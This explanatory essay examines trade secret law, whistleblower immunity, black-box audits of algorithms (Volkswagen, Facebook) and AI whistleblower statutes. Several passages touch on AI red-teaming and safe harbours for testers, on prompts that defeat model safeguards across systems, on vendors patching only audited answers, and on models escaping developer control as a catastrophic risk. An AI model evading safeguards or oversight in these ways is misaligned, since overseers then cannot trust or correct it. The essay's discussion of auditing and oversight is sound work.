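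All three are trial court decisions, which other courts do not have to follow. Rulings on the immunity are rare, even though Mondaq's *The DTSA Turns Ten* counts more than 9,500 cases under the Act in its first decade. An insider's lawyer therefore still cannot promise an early dismissal.

### What the immunity leaves out

The Act does not limit how many documents an insider may disclose, but its immunity covers disclosing them, not taking them. Katyal cites *JDS Uniphase v. Jennings*, a 2007 case under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, in which the court said that whistleblowing policy did not authorize disgruntled employees to "pilfer a wheelbarrow" full of proprietary documents. A court could take the same view today. That would be a particular problem for evidence about algorithms, because a model may discriminate only in combination with certain data. A few pages of code may therefore prove nothing,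 but an engineer who copies all the applicants' records may seem to have taken far too much.

Menell wanted insiders to be sure that consulting a lawyer would not break a nondisclosure agreement, but the immunity as enacted mentions only trade secret law. An employer could therefore still sue for breach of contract or, as Unum did, for taking its property. The Securities and Exchange Commission forbids employers from using confidentiality agreements to stop people from reporting to it, which helps people report securities violations but not a biased hiring model.

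The Act also states that it does not excuse unlawful access to material. An engineer who opens a colleague's test results without permission has immunity for giving them to an official, but may still be liable for opening them. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court reduced this risk by ruling that people do not break the main federal hacking law merely by misusing files they are entitled to open. Before that ruling, Katyal had recommended adding a whistleblower exception to the hacking law.

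Some harmful conduct is legal. If no law requires a firm to test its model, an employee who reveals that the firm skipped testing may have no violation to report, even if the model is dangerous.

The immunity does not cover disclosures to journalists, academics or the public, who will also find it hard to get the same material from the government. The Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold confidential business information. Until 2019, they usually had to show that releasing it would cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court then removed that requirement, so an agency can withhold information that a firm customarily keeps private and has supplied under an assurance of privacy. Some courts have also held that releasing such information is a crime.

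Even the insider's lawyer may struggle to use the material. Katyal notes that the Act does not provide for experts a lawyer might hire to examine an algorithm, although few lawyers could assess one alone.

### The European exception

The European Union's Trade Secrets Directive, also from 2016, allows some public disclosure. Katyal quotes one exception for freedom of expression and information, including media freedom, and another for revealing "misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity" if the person acted to protect the general public interest. The second exception can cover conduct that is wrong but legal, and neither limits disclosure to officials and lawyers. Under rules like these, the people who described Amazon's hiring models to Reuters would have had an argument against liability for any trade secrets they revealed.

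But an insider has to predict whether a judge will agree that the disclosure served the public interest, much as American insiders did before 2016. Suppose the insider in the earlier example thinks there is a 70% chance that a court would accept this argument. The expected liability then falls from \$120,000 to \$36,000. A reliable American immunity would reduce it to zero for a report to an official, but leave it at \$120,000 for a report to a journalist.

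### Whether to publish

Menell's proposal depends on officials acting on what they receive. Buccafusco and colleagues accept that a perfect regulator would make publication unnecessary, but give many examples of imperfect ones. Sealed disclosure would have added little in the Vioxx case, since the regulator already had the data. Menell mentions that the Securities and Exchange Commission took no action when an outside investigator warned it about Bernard Madoff's investment fraud, though he thinks concrete evidence from an insider would have made a difference.

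Suppose officials avert the harm in only half of the cases where they receive a true report in confidence, while publication always averts it. As before, 69% of reports are true and 1% of sealed disclosures leak. The table compares three invented secrets.

| Secret | Value to the firm | Harm averted by acting on a true report | Net benefit of sealed disclosure | Net benefit of publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
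| Code of a hiring model | \$50 million | \$5 million | \$1.2 million | −\$46.6 million |
| Records of workplace injuries | \$1 million | \$5 million | \$1.7 million | \$2.5 million |
| Data on a dangerous drug | \$50 million | \$200 million | \$68.5 million | \$88 million |

Publication is better for the injury records because they are worth little to competitors, and for the drug data because so much harm is at stake. For the drug data, publication is no longer better if officials act on more than about 64% of true reports.

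The main argument against publication is that it is irreversible. In this example, 31% of the published secrets would belong to firms that had done nothing wrong. Other firms might respond by investing less, or by giving regulators and their own staff less information. Some algorithms also work less well once people know how to game them.

Several proposals would allow publication only in some cases. Under one, a watchdog group that wants a secret released would post a bond and lose it if the secret proved harmless. If the bond covered the full \$50 million, a group that was 69% sure of its suspicions would expect to lose \$15.5 million, which few charities could afford. Varadarajan has argued for a defence modelled on fair use in copyright, under which courts would weigh several factors in each case. That could protect more disclosures than the 2016 Act does, but insiders would again have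 to guess what a court would decide.

Another approach is to separate evidence of harm from the commercially valuable part of a secret. Publishing the results of a bias test may reveal that a model marks down older applicants without helping a competitor copy the model. The legal scholar Camilla Hrdy would protect only information whose secrecy gives a firm a competitive advantage, which would exclude facts that are merely embarrassing. Buccafusco and colleagues doubt that courts could apply this distinction, because firms can usually claim that the same facts matter to competitors. But the distinction looks easier to draw for a test result than for a whole program.

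Christopher Morten and Amy Kapczynski, whose work Buccafusco and colleagues discuss, propose that the Food and Drug Administration release data on the safety and effectiveness of approved drugs to outside researchers, who would sign agreements restricting how they use the most sensitive material. The European Medicines Agency already uses such agreements. They suit medicine because patents give companies a reason to develop drugs even if researchers can see the trial data, and because many publicly funded scientists know how to analyse it. A company that makes hiring software usually has no patent to protect it, so it has more to lose if a researcher breaks the agreement.

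## Combining insider evidence with outside tests of an algorithm

Trade secret law lets anyone study how a finished product behaves, so outside researchers can test an algorithm without waiting for an insider's documents to become public. Their tests easily find some faults but almost never find others. An insider can tell the researchers where to look, and they can then test whether the insider was right.

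### What a black-box audit can establish

Auditors often test a system by sending it pairs of inputs that differ in only one respect. Suppose an auditor submits 500 pairs of job applications to a hiring model, and the applications in each pair are identical except that one applicant graduated 20 years before the other. The model treats both applicants alike in 445 pairs, rejects only the older one in 40, and rejects only the younger one in 15. If age made no difference, the model would reject only the older applicant about as often as only the younger one, and a split at least this lopsided against older applicants would happen by chance in about one in 2,000 audits.

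*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) compares the starting assumption of such a test to a legal presumption. Here the auditor presumes the model is fair and must find strong evidence that it isn't. A law could instead presume the model is unfair and make the vendor produce evidence that it is fair. The auditor also decides how unlikely a result must be before it counts against the model, which determines how many fair models will fail.

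Cen and Alur think auditors should have at least black-box access, which lets them submit inputs to a system and observe its outputs. A difference in outputs certainly comes from the system, whereas skewed training data may or may not affect its decisions. Black-box testing doesn't reveal the system's code, still works after the vendor replaces the model, and can be done before release.

### What tests miss

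While lobbying the European Union in 2021, Google said that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to source code, such as input-output tests. Casper, Kolt and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). A limited number of tests can reveal a failure but cannot prove that none exist.

Auditors cannot test every group thoroughly. Two sexes, five ethnic groups, six age bands and the presence or absence of a disability make 120 combinations, so a budget of 6,000 applications allows 50 for each. With so few applications, chance alone typically shifts the difference between two groups' rejection rates by about ten percentage points, so an auditor could easily overlook a real difference of that size.

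Some faults appear only in rare circumstances. In 2016 a New York court refused to admit evidence from STRmix, a program that analyses DNA, because of doubts about its accuracy. Katyal explains that a mistake in one conditional command made a match with the defendant look less probable than it was, but took effect so seldom that even the developer had trouble detecting it. A New Jersey court ordered the maker of a breathalyzer to disclose its code. The device's error detection turned out to be switched off, so it could seem to work normally while running invalid instructions.

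Casper and colleagues point out that a vendor that knows which questions auditors will ask can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

A firm's hidden actions may leave no trace in an algorithm's outputs. Cen and Alur acknowledge that black-box tests cannot establish what developers intended or whether they followed good practice. Such tests also cannot recover a result that the firm threw away. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that the information AI companies publish rarely shows whether they softened or withheld negative findings.

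Outsiders also cannot query a system that a company uses only internally. AI companies use their own models to write code and speed up research, often with fewer safeguards than the public versions have. Kwon and Casper (2026) note in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that an internal system does not attract the user complaints, press coverage and scrutiny from competitors that a released product does, so regulators may not know that it exists.

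### A tip as a guide to where to look

Suppose a hiring model malfunctions under one of 10,000 input conditions, such as a career gap combined with a foreign degree and a particular employer's settings. An auditor who can test only 50 conditions, chosen at random, has a 0.5% chance of finding that one. If an insider narrows the possibilities to 100, the chance rises to 50%.

A tip can help even if it is unreliable. Let $r$ be the probability that the fault is among the 100 conditions the insider named. Testing one of those conditions finds the fault with probability $r/100$, while testing any other condition finds it with probability $(1-r)/9{,}900$, so following the tip is better whenever $r$ is above 1%. In the earlier example with a false-report rate of 3%, a report was 69% reliable. If $r$ is also 69%, the auditor's chance of finding the fault is 34.5%, which is 69 times the chance without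 a tip.

Unreliable tips therefore do less harm when an auditor can test them than when an official has to decide whether to believe them. Each false tip still uses up tests, but the auditor can rule it out by checking all 100 conditions.

A clean result is also more informative after a tip. If the auditor tests 50 of the 100 named conditions and finds nothing, the probability that the fault is among them falls from 69% to 53%. For an auditor who has no tip and thinks there is a 10% chance that the model has such a fault somewhere, 50 clean tests at random should lower that estimate only to 9.95%. A vendor that advertises passing an audit done without a tip has therefore shown almost nothing about rare faults.

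### From a tip to a confirmed finding

To become public knowledge, an insider's suspicion about an algorithm usually has to pass through four steps:

1. The insider identifies a behaviour, and ideally the inputs and the version of the model that produce it.
2. A lawyer or official receives the code, data or test records.
3. Experts use this material to reproduce the behaviour.
4. Outside researchers confirm it on the live system.

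If each step succeeds 70% of the time, only 24% of tips end in a confirmed finding.

The second step can fail if the insider brings the wrong material. Code alone reveals little, as Katyal warns, so investigators have to run it on data to see what it does. An insider who can bring only a few files might do better to bring the records of a failed test than the program itself.

Casper and colleagues explain how internal records help auditors test an algorithm. The developer's findings show which questions remain open. A description of the methods may reveal a shortcut, such as having an unrepresentative group of people produce the training data, which suggests what biases to look for. Working code and settings can save an auditor weeks or months of preparation.

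The third step needs hired experts, whom the 2016 Act leaves out. Katyal thinks one can at least argue for extending the immunity to them. Until Congress or the courts do so, an insider may be safer going to an agency with its own technical staff. Bloch-Wehba suggests that expert bodies such as the Federal Trade Commission and the National Institute of Standards and Technology open whistleblower hotlines.

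Delay can also make an insider's claim hard to test. AI systems change so often that an accurate audit may be misleading within days or weeks, according to Brundage and colleagues. By the time an official has found an expert, the firm may have replaced the model. If outside researchers then find nothing, they cannot tell whether the insider was wrong or the firm has fixed the fault. They could tell with dated records and a saved copy of the old version, but the firm usually controls both.

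Because a sealed disclosure is confidential, an official who receives one cannot simply pass it on to a university. The official could instead publish what to test for and keep the code secret, for example by announcing that a hiring model seems to reject people who have both a career gap and a foreign degree. Researchers could check this, and competitors would learn little about how to build the model. The firm might still claim that the behaviour is a trade secret, so officials would probably need clear legal authority to make such announcements.

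### Volkswagen's emissions software

The Volkswagen case shows what outside tests, an insider and an analysis of code can each contribute. Researchers at West Virginia University drove three diesel cars around California with measuring equipment on board. Their May 2014 report, *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014), found that one car emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, depending on the route, and another 5 to 20 times the limit. The third met the limit except on a hilly route. The report did not name the makes, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identified the two worst as Volkswagens.

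Both cars were below the emissions limit on the test rig at a California state laboratory but failed on the road, so comparing the two results for the same car worked like testing a matched pair of inputs. The work was also cheap, with an award of about \$69,387 for the project (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016).

Thompson and colleagues could not say why the results differed. The cars showed no fault codes. Cold engines pollute more, but the road tests began with warm ones. The researchers suspected that one car emitted more while it was burning soot out of its filter, but this raised emissions by 97% at most, far too little to explain a factor of 15. The other Volkswagen met the limit on flat stretches of highway with the cruise control on, so its pollution equipment could evidently work outside a laboratory. Because they had tested only three cars, the researchers declined to generalize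 to other vehicles.

Their results led the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and California's Air Resources Board to investigate. For more than a year Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions. The agencies could put strong pressure on the company because it could not sell its 2016 diesel models in the United States without their approval.

On 19 August 2015, a Volkswagen employee went against supervisors' instructions and told California officials that some cars treated their emissions differently on a test rig and on the road, according to the statement of facts that Volkswagen accepted when it pleaded guilty in 2017. The company formally admitted the deception two weeks later. Biodiesel Magazine's *US EPA busts VW on diesel emissions cheat device VW responds* gives the EPA's account, in which the company made the admission after the agencies demanded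 an explanation.

On 18 September the EPA formally accused Volkswagen of breaking the Clean Air Act. The notice covered four-cylinder diesel cars from model years 2009 to 2015, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. The EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* states that these cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of pollution. A week after the notice, the agency announced that it would start screening cars for such software.

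The public learned how the mechanism worked when independent researchers took the software apart. Contag, Li and colleagues explain in *How They Did It* that official tests follow a published pattern of speeds so that anyone can repeat them fairly. The engine's computer compared the time and distance driven with stored copies of those patterns. If the car departed from all of them, the computer switched to settings that controlled pollution less strictly. More tests on the rig would never have found the fault, because every official test took place under conditions that kept the stricter settings on.

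Contag and colleagues then wrote a program to search for the same trick in other versions of the software. It examined 926 versions and found a potential cheating device in 406 of them, spanning eight years. In 247 of these, they confirmed that the trick changed how much exhaust gas the engine recirculated. Recirculating exhaust gas is one of the main ways to reduce nitrogen oxides. This method was at least 100 times faster than testing cars on a rig.

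They also found that software versions released for some Passats in December 2014 had begun to check the angle of the steering wheel as well, which could help reveal a test because nobody needs to steer on a rig. California was already investigating by then, so the company may have been refining its cheating software while under suspicion. If so, the outside tests alone had not stopped the violation and might eventually have become less able to detect it.

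The code analysis depended on internal documents. Bosch, which made the engine computers, had written technical descriptions of the software for car manufacturers. These were not normally public, but Contag and colleagues found copies on websites for people who modify their cars. The documents, in which the cheating function appears as an "acoustic condition", were strong evidence that Bosch had written the code and that Volkswagen had switched it on, whereas an employee of either company might have seen only that company's part.

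Even complete code does not show who approved the deception or why, so lawyers and investigators had to work that out from other evidence. The New York attorney general alleged, for example, that the soot filter would last only 50,000 miles in normal use, although the law required 120,000, so Volkswagen had a reason to reduce wear on it.

In 2009, an insider could have saved the EPA six years by telling it to test the cars on a road, without handing over any code. The same researchers found a simpler device in the Fiat 500X, where one part of the pollution controls followed different rules once the engine had run for 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes. To detect that device, a tester only needed to be told to drive for longer than that.

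### The Facebook disclosures

Much of what matters about a social network is its effect on users, which is harder for outsiders to measure than a Volkswagen's exhaust emissions. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, gave tens of thousands of pages of internal documents to the Securities and Exchange Commission, Congress and the Wall Street Journal. The Journal reported that, according to an internal slide, Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls.

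A researcher can use fake accounts to find out what Instagram shows to a 14-year-old, but not how real 14-year-olds feel afterwards. That requires access to the users, and preferably to records of what each of them saw, and Facebook had both.

Facebook objected that the figure applied only to girls who already had body image issues. The research also relied on teenagers' own views of what had caused their feelings, so it was weak evidence of cause and effect. Outsiders could not repeat it with better methods because they lacked the data. In a reversal of the Volkswagen case, the documents were excellent evidence of what Facebook's staff had been told, which no audit could have revealed, but poorer evidence of what Instagram does to people.

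Another disclosure showed that Facebook had exempted millions of prominent users from some or all of its normal enforcement of the rules. Facebook described the system as a second check to avoid mistakes. Outside tests could in principle have detected the exemptions, but researchers who opened new accounts to study enforcement would have missed them, because those accounts would not have belonged to prominent users.

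Academics learned of the research in September 2021 because Haugen had disclosed it to the Journal as well as to officials. The 2016 Act does not cover the disclosure to the Journal.

### The outside researcher's legal risk

People who test algorithms from outside may need legal protection too. After the 2018 ruling in *Sandvig v. Sessions*, researchers who set up fake accounts to study discrimination on job sites still risked prosecution for hacking. In March 2020 the same court removed most of that risk. It held in the same case, by then called *Sandvig v. Barr*, that merely breaking a consumer website's terms of service is not a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. That meant the researchers' plans were not criminal, so the court dismissed the case as moot.

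Other courts do not have to follow that decision. The Supreme Court also read the law narrowly in *Van Buren* a year later, but left open whether a contract alone can make access unauthorised. A company can still sue for breach of contract or block a researcher's access. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers at New York University who were studying political advertisements with data that volunteers had donated.

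*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, requested by Governor Gavin Newsom, states that AI companies' terms often prohibit research into the safety of their systems (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). Researchers who find flaws may fear losing their accounts or being sued. Even a small risk can deter an academic. A 5% chance of a \$400,000 lawsuit has an expected cost of \$20,000, more than a quarter of the award for the road tests in California.

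In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for a *safe harbour*, a promise not to penalize people who test AI systems in good faith. In *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues call for two kinds of protection. A legal safe harbour would prevent lawsuits, and a technical one would prevent companies from suspending researchers' accounts. People who look for security flaws in ordinary software already have similar protections.

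The main objection is that a company cannot easily tell a researcher from somebody who wants to misuse its model, since both may try to make the model produce dangerous answers. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend protecting only auditors who follow established good practice, and warn against leaving nobody liable for harm.

Bommasani and colleagues recommend notifying those who can fix a flaw before publishing details that would help attackers. Several companies may need the notice, because a prompt that defeats the safeguards of one language model often works on others. If an image model readily produces sexual images of children, the suppliers of its training data should check that data for real abuse images, and the makers of applications built on the model should check their products. In 2025 no adequate system existed for sending such reports to everyone who needed them.

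Advance notice gives a developer time to fix a flaw or to hide it. Casper and colleagues note that training a model on the examples in a report may not fix the underlying problem. Researchers can check for this by withholding some of the failing inputs and testing them after the repair. An insider might know whether the engineers looked for the cause or only stopped the model from failing on the reported examples.

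### Compelled access

Governments can also force a firm to open its records. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to undergo an independent audit every year, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover for breaking the rules. Cen and Alur add that the Act gives researchers special access to data and systems, so they can examine questions that regulators may not have considered. Such access could have let outsiders study Instagram's effects without waiting for a leak.

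Compelled access works poorly if officials do not know what to ask for. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in September 2025, would let regulators request code, data and the internal parameters of a model. Kwon and Casper point out that regulators would first have to know which companies to investigate, and they have no reason to look for a system that never leaves the company. They describe this problem as circular, because regulators need information to begin oversight but can compel it only through oversight. An insider can break the circle by telling officials that the system exists.

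Brundage and colleagues propose audits that fall between a voluntary test and an official investigation. Private auditors would examine models, training methods and the records of safety decisions, and interview staff. The proposal has four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, the best the industry offered in January 2026, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out serious deception, but nobody yet knew how to carry out audits at the top two levels.

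Until such audits are possible, an insider may be the only person who can say that a company has given its auditors a misleading set of records. A private auditor is not an official and usually not a lawyer, so an engineer who gives the auditor a file that the company chose to leave out may have no immunity under the 2016 Act. Extending the immunity to cover disclosures to accredited auditors with a duty of confidentiality would fit the logic of sealed disclosure.

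Firms worry that auditors will leak their secrets. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can work at the company's offices or run their tests through a controlled connection, without holding a copy of the model. They think the company's own employees may be the greater danger, since competitors regularly try to recruit them.

### Whether the measures reinforce or replace one another

Let $t$ be the probability that somebody proves a violation after an insider has reported it, and $u$ the probability that somebody proves it when no insider has. The overall probability of proof is

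$$D = qt + (1-q)u$$

Immunity raises the true-report rate, $q$. Its benefit is the increase in $q$ multiplied by $t-u$, the difference that a tip makes. Outside testing can raise both $t$ and $u$. It makes immunity more valuable if it raises $t$ more than $u$, and less valuable if it raises $u$ more than $t$.

The table applies this to three invented violations. As in earlier examples, immunity raises the true-report rate from 36% to 60%. An insider's documents alone prove the violation 20% of the time, and nobody can prove it without a tip or one of the outside measures. The common fault affects a fifth of all inputs, so 50 random tests are almost certain to find it. The rare fault affects one condition in 10,000, and testers who learn of the tip find it half the time. For the discarded results, officials can demand the firm's records, which gives them an 80% chance of proof after a tip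 but only 2% without one, because they seldom choose the right firm.

| Violation | Outside measure | Neither | Immunity only | Outside measure only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common fault in a live product | Safe harbour for testers | 7% | 12% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| Rare fault in a live product | Safe harbour for testers | 7% | 12% | 22% | 36% |
| Discarded test results | Power to demand records | 7% | 12% | 30% | 49% |

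For the common fault, a safe harbour replaces immunity, because testers would find the problem anyway. For the rare fault, the two measures reinforce each other. Immunity adds about 5 percentage points on its own and 14 when testers are free to follow up the tip. The power to demand records similarly reinforces immunity in the case of discarded results, where immunity adds 19 points. A safe harbour would not help there, because testing the product cannot recover a deleted file.

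The result for the rare fault assumes the tip reaches the testers. If confidentiality prevents the official from telling them where to look, they have to search at random, and the safe harbour adds only about half a point whether or not insiders have immunity. A legislature that protected both insiders and testers but gave them no lawful way to communicate would gain little from combining the two protections.

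Enough testers can make up for the lack of a tip. Bommasani and colleagues argue that thousands of people are willing to evaluate AI models, far more than any company employs to do so. If 200 teams each test 50 of the 10,000 conditions at random, without coordinating, there is a 63% chance that at least one finds the fault. If they divide the conditions among themselves, they are certain to find it. A shared system for reporting flaws would help them divide the work. But the number of possible inputs to a language model is far larger than 10,000, so tips should remain valuable for finding the rarest failures.

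Outside testing may also change how many insiders report. In the first version of the reporting example, immunity left retaliation as the only cost, at \$200,000, and insiders valued fixing the problem at up to \$500,000. Suppose they care only about whether it is fixed. If an insider's documents have just a 20% chance of achieving that, even the most committed insider values the attempt at \$100,000 and stays silent. If testers raise the chance to 60%, about a third of insiders will report. But if outsiders are bound to find the fault anyway, fewer insiders will report, because those who want it fixed can avoid retaliation by waiting.

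Compelled access also helps protect insiders if officials sometimes use it on firms that nobody has accused, because an audit is then not a sure sign that someone informed. But like immunity, compelled access gives firms a reason not to run tests. Combining the two could therefore leave less evidence to find, unless the law also requires firms to test their products and keep the results.

Bloch-Wehba borrows a distinction from research on Congress between "police patrol" oversight, in which officials inspect regularly, and "fire alarm" oversight, in which they wait for complaints. She warns that lawmakers who respond only to complaints may concentrate on the latest scandal and neglect problems that no insider has reported. Whistleblower laws can add to this imbalance because they bring out more information on the subjects they cover than on others. Regular audits can correct this if officials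 choose some of their targets from areas where nobody has complained.

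## Protection for AI company staff and outside evaluators

Lawmakers wrote most whistleblower statutes for industries with familiar risks, where a serious danger usually involves breaking some rule. These statutes are a poor fit for the companies that develop the most capable AI models, whose staff may discover a danger that no law forbids. The company may also be able to withhold the shares that make up much of their pay. Often only a few people know a test result, so an informant is easy to identify. Outsiders cannot test the models that a company uses only internally.

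### The OpenAI contracts and the Right to Warn letter

In May 2024 the public learned that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to sign broad nondisclosure and non-disparagement terms or lose shares they had already earned. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) reports that the terms would have indefinitely barred them from criticising the company, even on the basis of public facts. Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, refused to sign, risking nearly \$2 million. OpenAI apologised after the press coverage and promised not to enforce the terms.

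In June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts both episodes.

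The dispute gives a rare indication of how much money employees can lose by speaking out. In the earlier example, insiders valued fixing a problem at up to \$500,000. An employee who holds \$2 million in shares and sees a 30% chance of losing them has an expected loss of \$600,000, so no insider in that example would report at that risk, with or without immunity. Kokotajlo evidently cared more than that about being free to speak. But he is as unrepresentative as the famous whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample, and colleagues who signed and kept their shares attracted no attention.

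Disclosure immunity would not have helped him, because a former employee who criticises a company using public facts discloses no secret, and OpenAI threatened to withhold shares rather than sue.

### The law in December 2026

California's law matters most because most of the leading developers have their headquarters there. Section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, as printed in the California Legislature's *2021 California Code* (2021), protects employees in every industry who report violations of the law. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) added protection for some people who report catastrophic risks from AI. The bill applies to *frontier developers*, which have trained or started to train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Frontier developers with annual revenue above \$500 million have extra duties, such as publishing and following a safety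 framework.

New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Its original version protected employees and contractors who reported dangers, but Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that legislators removed that section in March 2026. Staff in New York must therefore rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which is broader than California's.

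The European Union's AI Act applies the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive to breaches of the Act. Under the Directive, people who report a breach are immune from liability for disclosing information, including trade secrets, if they had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary.

The main federal proposal is the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792), which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties. Neither it nor the House version, H.R. 3460, has become law. In August 2026, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed only one enacted AI law, the Take It Down Act, which deals with intimate images published without consent.

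| Law | Who can report | What they can report | To whom | Disclosure immunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Employees | Violations of law | Government agencies, managers, colleagues able to correct the problem | No, only anti-retaliation protection |
| California SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Specific and substantial dangers from a catastrophic risk, or violations of the Act | The Attorney General, federal authorities, managers, certain colleagues | No, but it bans contracts that prevent these reports |
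| New York's general law (the RAISE Act adds nothing) | Employees and contractors | Violations of law, or substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety | Supervisors and public bodies | No, only anti-retaliation protection |
| EU AI Act and Whistleblower Directive | Employees, contractors, volunteers and suppliers' staff | Breaches of the AI Act | The employer, authorities, and in limited cases the public | Yes |
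| S. 1792 and H.R. 3460 (not enacted) | Current and former employees and contractors | Violations of federal law involving AI, security weaknesses, and failures to respond to substantial and specific dangers | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers, certain colleagues | No, only anti-retaliation protection |

The federal bill is much wider than SB 53 in one respect. It defines AI so broadly that it would probably protect an engineer who reported age discrimination by a hiring model, a danger SB 53 would not cover.

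In September 2026, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Whether SB 53's whistleblower rules would survive presumably depends on the bill's final wording.

### Dangers that break no law

Bullock and Arnold imagine a company whose safety tests show that its new model can plan cyberattacks costing tens of millions of dollars. Under pressure to compete, the company releases the model with safeguards that its staff think anyone could get around, and misrepresents the test results. It is unclear whether any of this is illegal, so an employee fired for reporting it to a government agency might have no legal remedy.

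SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly, which limits how much it would help this employee. A single incident must threaten death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than \$1 billion in damage. The risk must also come from a model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping its developer's or user's control, or committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, which excludes attacks that a human directs, however large. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* calls the casualty threshold unprecedented and notes that New York's general law covers serious harm to even one person. It also predicts that the threshold will discourage reports, because an engineer can rarely calculate how many people a new kind of risk might kill.

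SB 53 helps the employee more by making it a violation of state law for a large developer to break its published safety framework or make a materially misleading statement about whether it follows the framework. Any employee can report such a violation under section 1102.5, not just those with responsibility for critical incidents. The 2016 trade secret immunity should apply too, because the employee suspects a violation of law. In the example, the employee would do better to report the false statement about the tests than the danger itself.

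This gives developers a reason to write vague frameworks, which are harder to violate. Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries give officials information about systems they could not otherwise see. But the duty covers only assessments a company has carried out, so, like disclosure immunity, it can discourage companies from running them.

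The alternative is to protect reports of any serious danger, as the federal bill roughly does. Employers may object that "danger" is vague and will attract mistaken reports. The earlier formulas can be used to estimate how much this matters. Suppose 10% of new models have a serious hidden danger, and a quarter of these dangers break a law. Suppose also that when the law protects only reports of violations, insiders report 60% of the illegal dangers and 10% of the legal ones, and the false-report rate is 1%. The true-report rate is then 22.5%. Under a danger standard, assume the true-report rate rises to 60% and the false-report rate to 6%.

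| | Chance of a danger after a report | Share of uncertainty resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Violations only | 71% | 14% |
| Any serious danger | 53% | 26% |

The danger standard leaves officials better informed overall, and would still do so at any false-report rate below about 13%. But an official who needs to be two-thirds sure before acting would act on reports under the narrower law and ignore them under the danger standard. The danger standard is therefore much more useful if the office can check reports.

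The standard is also less vague than it looks, because federal employees have had similar protection for decades and courts have often interpreted the phrase "substantial and specific danger". *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), a paper from two nonprofits, the AI Whistleblower Initiative and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, criticizes a different part of the federal bill, which protects reports of a company's "failure to appropriately respond" to such a danger. That phrase has no precedent in federal whistleblower law. Gitau and colleagues fear that whistleblowers would have to prove both that the danger existed and that the response was inadequate, and that employers could point to any cosmetic measure as a response.

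The burden would probably be lighter than that, because the bill also protects people who reasonably believe that the company has failed to respond. But an engineer who finds a danger may not know what senior managers did about it, which makes it hard to form such a belief. Removing the phrase would let the engineer report the danger and leave officials to find out how managers responded.

### Contractors and evaluators

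AI companies often use contractors to look for dangerous behaviour in models, and let independent organisations test some models before release. These people may notice that a company has published only the favourable results, or designed a test in a way that understates what a model can do.

An early draft of SB 53 covered contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers (Institute for Law & AI, *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*). The enacted version covers only employees, and it protects reports of catastrophic risks only when they come from employees with responsibility for critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the narrowing to late amendments. Employees with this responsibility could be just a few members of a safety team or everyone who works on information security, and a court may have to decide.

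A narrow definition of "covered employee" makes informants easier to identify. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for covered employees, but the Institute for Law & AI thinks companies could often work out who had used it, especially if no one else were allowed to. If five people can use the channel and two of them worked on the test being reported, anonymity offers little protection.

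The federal bill covers contractors, but probably not the staff of an evaluation organisation, because they work for that organisation and the AI company may not pay it anything. Gitau and colleagues would extend the bill to anyone who has access to a non-public AI system, or to related safety information, under a written agreement. They compare the gap to one in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under that law, many because the whistleblower worked for a private subsidiary of a listed company. Congress later amended the law to include subsidiaries, and the Supreme Court ruled in *Lawson v. FMR* that it also covered contractors' employees.

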